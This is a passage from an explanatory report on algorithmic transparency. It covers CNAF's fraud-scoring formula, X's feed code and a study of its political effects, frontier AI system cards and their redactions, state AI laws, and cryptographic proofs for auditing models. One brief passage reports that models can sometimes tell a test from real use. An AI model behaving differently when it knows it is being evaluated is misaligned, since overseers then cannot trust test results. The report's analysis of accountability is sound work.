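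The new model is a logistic regression, which is far easier to read than Rotterdam's 500 trees. Each characteristic has an odds ratio, by which the program multiplies the odds of a large overpayment (the probability that one occurs divided by the probability that it does not). A household with a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9. If it also received more than €250 a month of the *prime d'activité*, an in-work benefit (odds ratio 2.7), and had a child over 19 (1.5), with everything else unchanged, its odds would be 1/9 × 2.7 × 1.5, or 0.45, which is a risk of 31%. These ratios apply to months before the agency began filling in people's income declarations for them. A second set applies to later months, and the final score combines the two.

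CNAF avoided one weakness of the Dutch models by training its own on 12,000 files that it had selected at random and checked. It also excluded gender, address, nationality and past investigations.

La Quadrature and its allies used the published ratios to argue that the model still discriminates by family situation and poverty. An income of at least twice the minimum wage cuts a household's odds by half or more, while receiving several of the benefits meant for poorer families raises them. They also found in the code that the variable for children who are students covers only those over 16, a detail CNAF had left out of its explanation. CNAF replies that a model of errors in means-tested benefits can't avoid using economic circumstances. It adds that the model targets households with a low income more than those with none, because people with nothing to declare make fewer mistakes.

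The formula alone does not show how the model affects groups that are not among its variables. The claimants relied on an internal CNAF study from October 2025, which compared recipients with the highest 5% of scores to all recipients. By their account, it found that single mothers and households headed by people from outside the European Union were overrepresented among the high scores, although neither gender nor nationality is a variable. CNAF disputed the study's reliability in court, even though its own statistics department had produced it. La Quadrature du Net wrote in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that it expected a public hearing in the spring.

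Even the highest scores do not show exactly whom CNAF investigates, because inspectors see a list ranked by score but also plan their routes and use other information. Under the 2018 model, 37% of files scoring 0.9 or more went unchecked for at least a year, according to ethics committee minutes published by CNAF (2025). The committee also heard that inspectors checked almost all of the top 1%. CNAF plans to monitor which groups its inspectors actually check under the new model.

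### Privacy and evasion

The objection that publishing such models exposes personal data applies most strongly to training records. Rotterdam's contained no names but described people's relationships, debts and mental health in so much detail that an acquaintance might have recognised someone. After consulting privacy experts and lawyers, the reporters restricted access to the records and decided to delete them after publication.

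Outsiders can sometimes test a model without the real records. Lighthouse Reports generated an artificial dataset that imitated the patterns in Rotterdam's data, and most of its tests gave similar results on the artificial data. Other people can use this dataset to repeat the work, though it does not reproduce every pattern. *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, a later project, also built on the released model. Amsterdam kept the real records on its own computers, so outsiders had to trust the city's calculations. CNAF's formula contains no information about any individual, so privacy is a weak reason to keep such a formula secret.

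The other objection is that people who know how a score works can evade checks, which is why Reddit withheld part of its ranking code. The risk depends on the variables. Claimants cannot change their age, the strongest factor in Rotterdam, and would lose money if they gave up a benefit to lower a CNAF score. But CNAF's model also nearly triples the odds for people who have lowered the income on at least two pre-filled declarations by more than €150 a month on average, if the agency has not verified the changes. Someone who wanted to under-report income could now stay below that amount.

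Such a person could still be caught in other ways. CNAF draws 6,000 files at random each year, and 92% of its checks are automatic corrections based on data from other agencies. CNAF still offered the source code on its website in April, three months after it began using the model (CNAF, 2026). It is not yet clear whether claimants have changed what they declare in response.

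## X's feed: published code and experiments on users

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has published much of the code that fills its users' feeds, but not the full model that ranks the posts. Without that model, nobody outside X can calculate how high a post will appear in someone's feed, the way reporters who had Rotterdam's model could calculate anyone's score. A group of academics instead studied the feed by randomly switching its algorithm on or off for thousands of people.

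### How X chooses posts

X (2026) explains in the notes to its code how the system fills the "For you" feed, which users see when they open the app. The system first gathers candidate posts. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another, Phoenix, searches posts from all other accounts. Phoenix turns the user's past activity into a list of numbers, does the same for every post, and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts, and posts containing muted words.

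Phoenix next predicts how the user would react to each remaining post. It does this with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, which X adapted from the Grok model made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The transformer estimates the probability of 15 reactions, such as liking the post, replying, reposting, following the author or reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

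score = Σ (weight × probability of the reaction)

Likes, replies and reposts have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones. The system then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and selects the posts with the highest scores. A final filter removes deleted posts, spam and violent material.

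The order of posts depends on weights that X sets and on parameters that the model learns from users' past activity. In 2023 a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. For a provocative opinion, the chances are 5% and 2%. Based on these two reactions alone, the photo scores 0.17 and the opinion 0.30, so the opinion ranks higher even though the user is four times as likely to like the photo.

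### Four releases

Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022, has had the company publish feed code at least four times.

| Release | Weights | Trained ranking model | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Yes | No | No |
| January 2026 | No | No | No |
| May 2026 | No | Small version only | No |
| August 2026 | Yes | Small version only | No |

With the 2023 release, Twitter became the first major social media platform to publish its formula for predicted engagement, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. But the code did not define the machine-learning models that much of the system relied on (Fortune, 2023). Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called it "highly redacted", though he saw no sign that the published parts were inauthentic. Musk promised regular updates but did not deliver them, according to Social Media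 Today.

In January 2026 X published code for its new system built around Grok. The model folder, as listed in *x-algorithm/phoenix* (2026), contained programs for building and running the model but no trained parameters. The weights that set how much each user action counts toward a post's score were also missing. As heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* pointed out, a reader could tell that a block lowers the score and a reply raises it, but not by how much.

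On May 15 X added to its published code a small trained version of Phoenix (about 3 gigabytes) and a program that runs both the search for posts and the ranking. *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* (Roberg, 2026) describes a failed attempt to build the surrounding software. The code referred to more than 60 settings by name, including the weights for likes and reports, but the file that should have contained their values was missing. Outsiders could therefore run the small model but not combine its predictions the way X did.

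In July Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that it matched the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The August 13 release made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, and it included the working weights and the code for filtering posts. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that, under these weights, copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as liking it.

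X still did not release the full ranking model. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026), a blogger's reading of the August code, X's documentation describes the live model as larger than the released one, with more layers, but does not give its size. The live model also keeps learning from new activity, while the released model is frozen. A researcher who runs the released model can learn how it ranks posts, but users may see a different ranking.

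### What readers can learn from the code

The code is most informative about fixed rules. Onyx Digital Intelligence traced how X handles coordinated spam in replies. A language model reads a thread and flags replies that look like spam, and a series of fixed checks then confirms or rejects each flag. If the checks confirm that a reply is spam, the system sets its score to zero and attaches a label that can limit its visibility.

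Some replies never reach the language model. The system skips threads whose author has fewer than 1,000 followers, so it does not protect small accounts from this kind of spam. It also skips replies from accounts with a high internal reputation score or a grey badge, which X gives to governments and international bodies. X did not mention these exemptions in its announcement. An outsider would have struggled to discover them by watching feeds, because an unlabelled reply looks the same whether X examined it or skipped it.

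X withheld the instructions it gives the language model. It wrote in a code comment that this was to "reduce gameability", meaning to keep spammers from using the instructions to avoid detection. That is plausible, since someone with the exact instructions could test different wordings on a similar model until one got through. But without the instructions, outsiders cannot check what the model treats as spam, or whether it treats some opinions as spam more readily than others.

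The security argument for withholding the weights was weaker. X left them out in January "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). It published weights in August, so either the risk had been small or X had found a way to manage it.

Musk presented the January release as a victory for transparency and said no other social media company did the same. Engadget agreed that X was the only major network to have published parts of its recommendation algorithm. But John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said the release gave the false impression that outsiders could use it to audit the system. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, could not reproduce the feed because he had the code but not the model. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University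 wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data may be biased however carefully X designs the rest of the system.

X has since met some of these objections by releasing the weights and the small model, but it has not provided the full model or its training data. Thickstun's broader concern was that more of the ranking now happens inside a neural network that even X's engineers may not understand. This is a change of degree, because the Knight First Amendment Institute described the 2023 system as already using machine-learned predictions, although Lazzaroni told Engadget that it had ranked posts by their actual numbers of likes and replies. X says it has removed every feature that engineers designed by hand and most of the simple rules.

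Readers of the published code also cannot tell whether it is the code X runs. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* recounts that critics have accused X of increasing the reach of Musk's own posts. Even if the published code contained no such boost, the live system could have one. The outside review that Musk promised in July could settle this if the reviewers had access to the live system.

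X also began testing a tool to help users find out whether X has "shadowbanned" their posts, or quietly limited their visibility (Bell, 2026, *X is testing a tool*). Users who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file that lists any labels X attached to their account or posts. The test covers a random selection of eligible accounts that are at least a year old. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, suggested giving the file and the source code to a language model, which could explain what affects a user's visibility. The explanation would cover labels and rules, but not the predictions that Phoenix made about each potential reader.

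Even a complete ranking formula would not show how many people a post reaches. In 2023 the code gave paying subscribers' posts a higher score. The Knight First Amendment Institute estimated that this could multiply a post's reach by less than two or by more than four, depending on the user and the post, because readers' reactions feed back into later rankings. Only Twitter could have run the experiment needed to know the size of the effect.

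### An experiment without X's help

Outsiders can also run some experiments. In 2023 X let people choose between the algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, newest first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) used this setting to test the algorithm without X's cooperation.

The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, between July and September 2023. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the last one.

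Before the study, 3,759 of these people had used the algorithmic feed and 1,206 the chronological one, so the researchers could run two experiments at once. They compared chronological-feed users who switched to the algorithm with those who didn't, and algorithmic-feed users who switched it off with those who kept it.

| | Stayed chronological | Algorithm switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Algorithm switched off |
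|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Share of policy priorities that were typically Republican | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on raised the share of typically Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. All four differences in the first experiment were statistically significant. The researchers also combined every question about policy and current events into one index, which moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If opinions follow a bell curve, that shift would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.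 The change is modest, but it occurred over only seven weeks.

The algorithm did not measurably change which party people identified with or how they felt about supporters of each side. The shift in opinions seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Gauthier and colleagues compared participants by assigned feed, whether or not they had kept to it, which preserves the random assignment. The estimates for people who complied were very similar.

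### Why opinions did not shift back

Switching off X's feed algorithm had no significant effect on users' political opinions. A large study of Facebook and Instagram by academics and Meta during the 2020 US election had likewise found no detectable effect when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. That result does not show that feed algorithms have no influence on opinions, because the study tested only what happens when the algorithm is removed, and most of its influence may come before then.

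Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. With permission, they collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. A chronological feed shows whatever the followed accounts post, so these follows still affect a person's feed after the algorithm is turned off. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

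This explanation is plausible but not certain, because no one in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who switched it off had already been using it before the study. Those who switched it on had previously chosen the chronological feed, and they were slightly older and more often had a degree. The lack of reversal remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such traits, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways that no survey measured. For example, they may have a stronger wish to control what they see, which might make them react differently to the same posts.

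### What donated feeds contained

To see what the algorithm changed, Gauthier and colleagues offered participants extra pay to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see in each feed. In the first survey 784 people did so, and in the last one 599 did. A language model labelled the political leaning of each of the 268,532 posts and the type of account it came from, and human annotators checked the labels.

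| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Posts by political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts by news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts by entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |

The algorithm more than halved the share of posts from news outlets and favoured posts with many likes. It raised the share of conservative posts more than that of liberal ones, although both feeds contained about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, partly because 46% of the participants were Democrats and 21% were Republicans. Conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political content in Democrats' feeds, and from 52.4% to 54.2% in those of Republicans and independents.

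Because the extension saved both feeds for each person, differences between donors do not explain these gaps. The donors may still be unrepresentative, because they made up only about 13% of the people who completed the first survey and the extension worked only in desktop Chrome.

The donated feeds do not show why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. The published formula adds up predicted reactions and has no term for politics, so the tilt may have come from what the models learned about users' behaviour. It may also predate Musk's takeover, since an earlier study cited by Gauthier and colleagues found that Twitter's first feed algorithm, introduced in 2016, already gave priority to right-wing content.

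The lower visibility of news outlets fits the findings of another audit, which studied Twitter before it became X. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King’s Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2026) found that accounts verified under the company's old system, such as those of businesses and government officials, got less exposure in the algorithmic feed than unverified accounts or those that paid for verification.

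### Why fake accounts can give different answers

Researchers can also study a feed with sock-puppet accounts. The feed ranks posts by what an account has done before, so a fake account's results depend on how its operator makes it behave.

Suppose a sock puppet likes some posts but never replies. The model will come to predict almost no replies from it. If its chances of liking the holiday photo and the provocative opinion are the same as in the earlier example, the photo scores 0.10 and the opinion 0.025. A researcher using this account would see the photo first, while the user who sometimes replies would see the opinion first, even though the formula and weights are the same for both. A study based on the sock puppet could therefore miss how often the feed shows provocative posts to people who argue.

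In the 2023 experiment, some users began following accounts that the algorithm had shown them, which changed what they saw later. A fake account would miss this effect unless its script included following new accounts. The platform may also detect fake accounts and treat them differently.

Sock puppets give the researcher more control. Two new accounts can be identical except that one follows a conservative politician and the other a liberal one, so later differences between their feeds probably come from whom they follow. Two real donors differ in too many other ways for such a comparison. Gauthier and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two feeds for each donor, which was possible only because X offered a chronological feed as a baseline. They could not use the two-feed comparison to isolate the effect of following one particular account.

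Researchers can also alter the feed on real users' screens. In a study that Gauthier and colleagues cite, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in X's algorithmic feed. This influenced people's feelings towards the other political side, whereas switching the whole algorithm on or off had not measurably done so. The study shows the effect of one kind of content, but it tested the researchers' own ranking rather than X's.

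### A newer feed

The 2023 experiment took place about a year before Musk endorsed Donald Trump, and X has since replaced the system it measured. The Grok-based model might favour conservative posts more strongly, less strongly or not at all, and nobody can tell which from the weights and the small model published in 2026.

Outsiders could repeat the experiment if X still offered both feeds. The researchers in 2023 paid each participant at most $10 and needed only an ordinary setting in the app. But as in 2023, X could modify the system without notice, even in the middle of a study.

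## Frontier AI developers: published risk reports with parts withheld

Gauthier and colleagues could study X's feed without X's help because X let every user turn the ranking algorithm off. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, give outsiders fewer ways to investigate the questions that worry governments most, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. Developers try to block requests for such help from ordinary customers, so the public learns about these abilities mainly from system cards, which are reports that developers publish with new models describing their tests and findings.

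Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two names. Any customer can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, but organisations have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has looser ones. A researcher can send Fable invented job applicants and measure bias, as earlier audits did with other models. If the same researcher asks how to modify a dangerous virus and Fable refuses, the refusal shows that a safeguard works, but not what the model could have explained without it.

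### What the cards disclose

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The table covers these releases and their September predecessors, which are described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Versions are in brackets. The thresholds for the newest models come from two commentaries on the cards, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

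| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Reaches CB-1 (5.1), not CB-2 (5.2) | Reaches High (6.2) |
| Cybersecurity | Strongest of any model the company had released (5.1) | Reaches Critical (6.2) |
| Speeding up AI research | Threshold not reached (5.2) | Reaches High (6.2) |
| Bias | Tests of political balance, stereotypes and election integrity (5.1) | No heading on bias or fairness in the first nine chapters (6) |
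| Training data | A "proprietary mix" (5.1) | "Diverse datasets" (6) |

Each company defines its own thresholds, so the two columns are not on the same scale. CB-1 means a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 means it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity means a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A company can still release a model that reaches a threshold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level and strengthened its protections.

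In the September card, Anthropic devoted about seven pages to bias, political balance and elections, and about 30 to biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. One of the bias tests is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which academics published in 2022. In a typical item, the model reads about an older man and a younger man and has to answer which of them struggles with technology. If the text doesn't give the answer, the model should say that it cannot tell, but a biased model picks the older man. A model can do well on such questions and still treat job applicants unequally. The large gaps that Karvonen and Marks found appeared only when the prompt described the employer, and the benchmark's questions don't describe one.

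The first nine chapters of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card cover matters such as harmful requests, medical answers, deception and monitoring. OpenAI modelled some of the test conversations on difficult cases from real use, choosing ones that its existing models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. Suppose a model fails in 10% of such conversations and never fails elsewhere. If they make up one in 10,000 of all conversations, it fails once in 100,000. If they make up one in 100, it fails once in 1,000. A reader who doesn't know how common the hard cases are can use the scores to compare two models, but not to estimate how often either does harm.

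The companies withhold most of what an outsider would need to rebuild or rerun anything. *Behold Mythos!*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not disclose the number of parameters, architecture, training data or training methods for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The September card links to a fuller risk report from August 2026, which Anthropic published with redactions.

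Test questions are often private too. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, a test OpenAI built for GPT-6.2 from 21 experimental results that seven academics had obtained in 2025 or 2026 and not yet made public. The model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that it supports a given hypothesis. Unpublished results are useful because the model can't have read the answers during training. But the test is small. If a model picked the right outcome in 15 of the 21 cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 86%, and outsiders could not add similar cases to narrow the range.

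### From a biology exercise to a published conclusion

Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 rests partly on an exercise with human participants. Sixteen people worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 16 on one about rare earths (a group of metals). They worked in teams with Mythos 5.2 and wrote reports, which graders scored. Mowshowitz quotes the results.

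A team of bacteriophage experts submitted the best report, but no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that people without Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to produce the submissions, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within a 16-hour limit without Mythos 5.2. Assuming eight-hour working days, the graders' 15-day estimate is 7.5 times that limit.

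Anthropic concluded that the model is very good at supporting literature reviews and computational analysis, but poor at judging what is new and which technical details matter. The company then left the model below CB-2.

| Stage | What Anthropic reported | What a reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 per scenario, including experts | That they resemble the people who might attempt the real thing |
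| Task | Two scenarios, on bacteriophages and rare earths | That skill at these tasks indicates skill at making weapons |
| Model | Claude Mythos 5.2 | That it was the released version, and that the teams got the best out of it |
| Scores | At most 3 out of 10 for feasibility | That other qualified graders would have agreed |
| Time saved | 15 working days without the model | That the graders' estimate is close, since it is not a measured time |
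| Conclusion | Below CB-2 | That a dangerous model would have scored differently |

The teams also reported significant problems with the software around the model, which Anthropic says did not necessarily reflect the model's ability. Disclosing these problems helps readers, but the problems also mean that a team with better tools might have scored higher. Mowshowitz agrees with the CB-2 decision but objects that readers need to know what higher score would have changed it. If the company doesn't set that score in advance, it can explain away any result.

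Readers can compare some conclusions with outside evidence. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 does not reach the company's threshold for speeding up AI research. A few days earlier METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. In September, by contrast, Anthropic reported that METR's tests of the previous model were consistent with its own assessment of low risk.

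Only the developer can find certain errors in a report. On September 22, nineteen days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI changed the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had configured the test wrongly. Two days after Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 appeared in June, the company corrected the model's name on several charts and the setting at which Fable 5 had done best on another test. An attentive reader might have noticed the wrong name on a chart, but not the wrong HealthBench configuration.

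Outsiders have started to audit these documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a review that assessed how transparent and verifiable five Anthropic system cards are, using cards from OpenAI and Google for comparison, but did not test the models.

Models can sometimes tell a test from real use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

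### What the law requires developers to publish

System cards were voluntary at first. Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has made some of their contents compulsory. The Act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It imposes its heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

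A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, when it uses outside evaluators and how it protects its models from theft. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

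The Act lets a developer redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

The developer initially decides what to remove, and no official has to approve it. If the state's attorney general later investigates, the retained copy provides a record of what the company knew when it published. The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

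Other information goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

SB 53 does not require a developer to measure bias. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A model that rejects thousands of qualified applicants falls outside that definition. New York City's Local Law 144 requires figures on race and sex but nothing about danger. Neither law sets a result that a system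 must achieve.

Two more states will add requirements for developers in 2027. From January 1, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of the year. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could compare a published report with the records behind it, which a reader of a redacted report cannot do.

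### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an academic study, scores 13 developers on openness using 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover matters such as training data, computing power, risk tests and how people use the model. A developer gets one point for each item it discloses adequately.

| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
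| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| Midjourney | 14 |
| xAI | 14 |

The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Changes in the indicators and in the companies covered may explain part of the fall. Some companies' scores fell steeply, including Meta's, from 60 to 31, and Mistral's, from 55 to 18.

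These scores date from December 2025, before SB 53 took effect and before either company released the models in the table of thresholds. They also give every indicator the same weight, so describing data suppliers can count as much as publishing the results of a weapons test. Companies earn points for publishing information, whether or not it is accurate. IBM's score of 95 means that it gives readers much more to examine than OpenAI does, but it doesn't show that IBM's models are safer or less biased.

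### Reasons for withholding, and their limits

Security is the strongest reason to withhold some details. A full account of a biological weapons test would have to include the tasks and good answers to them, which could help someone try to make such a weapon. Publishing the parameters of a model like Mythos 5.2 would let anyone run it without Anthropic's safeguards and retrain it to comply with requests it now refuses. Nobody could recall the copies afterwards. CNAF could publish its benefits formula at much less risk, because the worst likely result was that some claimants would avoid a check.

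The second reason for withholding details is to protect trade secrets. A developer spends heavily on choosing its data and training methods, and a competitor could use a detailed description to copy them at little cost. Developers also try to stop rivals from distilling their models, which means training other models on their answers. OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation for GPT-6.2, according to Mowshowitz.

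Tests also lose their value when they become public. Later models may learn the questions and answers from the web and score higher without being more capable. Bio-Probe avoids this only while the 21 results stay unpublished.

But none of these reasons covers everything developers leave out. Announcing in advance which score would put a model above CB-2 would not help anyone build a weapon. Selection rates for invented job applicants pose no security risk, and researchers have published them for many models. A developer could protect a test by releasing only a few sample questions, or by releasing the whole set once it has written a replacement. Even a sincere security claim can be too broad, as X's may have been when it withheld ranking weights it later published.

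The developer also has an interest in the outcome because it wants to sell the model. Yet it runs most of the tests and, under SB 53, decides which parts of its own report are too sensitive to publish. If it redacts a passage and cites "public safety", readers can't tell whether the passage contained dangerous information or an embarrassing result.

A developer could partly remedy this, without revealing the withheld text, by publishing a digital fingerprint of the unredacted report. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from the file. If the attorney general demanded the file four years later, running the same program would show whether anyone had altered even one character. SB 53 does not require this, but it would make the copy that developers must keep for five years more trustworthy. Cryptographers have worked out how to fingerprint a model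 in the same way, and how to prove some facts about it while keeping it secret.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed these techniques for automated decisions and argued that publishing code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. A tax authority, for example, has good reason to hide how it picks returns to audit, and even someone who reads the rule can't tell whether the authority followed it in a particular case. People need evidence that the authority fixed its rule in advance and applied it to everyone, which Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity.

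The first tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The owner cannot change the contents after sealing it, and nobody else can read them. Suppose a lender's formula has one weight for men and another for women, and the lender wants to show that the two are equal without revealing either. For each weight w, it picks a random number r and publishes

C = gʷ × hʳ mod p

Here p is a large prime number, g and h are fixed public numbers, and "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. The random number r hides the weight, because for every possible weight there is some r that would give the same C. To claim later that it sealed a different weight, the lender would have to find the matching r, and nobody knows a practical way to do that when p has many hundreds of digits and g and h are chosen properly.

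To illustrate the check with small numbers, let p = 23, g = 2, h = 3 and both weights be 5. The lender picks r = 7 for men and r = 4 for women.

1. It publishes the commitment for men, 2⁵ × 3⁷ mod 23, which is 18.
2. It publishes the commitment for women, 2⁵ × 3⁴ mod 23, which is 16.
3. It reveals the difference between its random numbers, 7 − 4 = 3, but neither number itself.
4. Anyone can now calculate 16 × 3³ mod 23. The answer is 18, which matches the commitment for men.

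The check works because the two commitments contain the same factor, 2⁵, and differ only in the power of 3. If the weights had been different, the lender would have needed another number to pass the last step. With a prime of 23 it could find one by trying every number, but with a realistic prime it could not.

A zero-knowledge proof extends this idea to almost any calculation. It lets someone prove to a checker that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For a neural network, the statement might be that the committed model produces a certain output from a certain input. Proving this means proving that billions of multiplications and additions were correct.

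Many systems translate the whole calculation into an equation between polynomials, which the checker tests at a random point instead of repeating every step. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the degree is one million and the checker picks from 2⁶¹ possible points, a false equation passes with a probability of at most 10⁶/2⁶¹, or less than one in a trillion.

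An audit of a secret hiring model could then proceed as follows.

1. The developer commits to the model's parameters and publishes the commitment.
2. The auditor chooses the invented applicants. The order matters, because a developer that saw the test first could commit to a model trained to pass it.
3. The developer runs the committed model on every applicant. It publishes the selection rates, with a proof that this model produced them.
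4. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment from the first step.

Producing such proofs takes less computation than it used to, but still a lot for large models. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) produced a proof of less than 200 kilobytes for one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. Running such a model without a proof takes seconds at most. For a paired test of 3,900 requests, with one run per request and 15 minutes per proof, the proofs would take 975 hours, or about 41 days, on a single machine. Several machines could share the work, and the delay would be acceptable for an annual audit but not for a customer waiting for a reply.

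Proofs are more practical for smaller models. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) presents a system designed specifically to prove fairness between groups. It moves the slow part of the proof to a later audit, so customers get their answers with little extra delay. For neural networks it ran 1,343 times as fast as earlier work, and it can handle models with tens of millions of parameters. Many credit-scoring and image-labelling models are within that limit, but the model in *zkLLM* is hundreds of times larger. Anthropic does not disclose how many parameters its models have, so outsiders can't calculate how much computation a proof for Mythos 5.2 would take.

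Even a flawless proof covers only the statement that someone chose to prove. The lender in the example has proved that its formula gives men and women the same weight. The formula could still reject more women because of their income or working hours, just as CNAF's formula can give single mothers high scores without using gender.

A proof also does not guarantee that its inputs are true. If a lender claims equal error rates on past loans, the proof confirms the arithmetic, but the lender may have supplied false repayment records or left out unfavorable cases. Guidehouse's reports on Meta's housing ads did not guarantee that their inputs were true either.

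The commitment also has to cover the system that people use. Otherwise a company could prove that one model is fair and serve customers with another. To rule this out, it would have to attach a proof to each of its ordinary answers, or commit to all of them and then prove those in a random sample that the auditor picks afterwards. It would need a new commitment whenever it retrained the model. For Fable 5.2, the statement would also have to include the safeguards around the model, because they determine whether a customer gets an answer.

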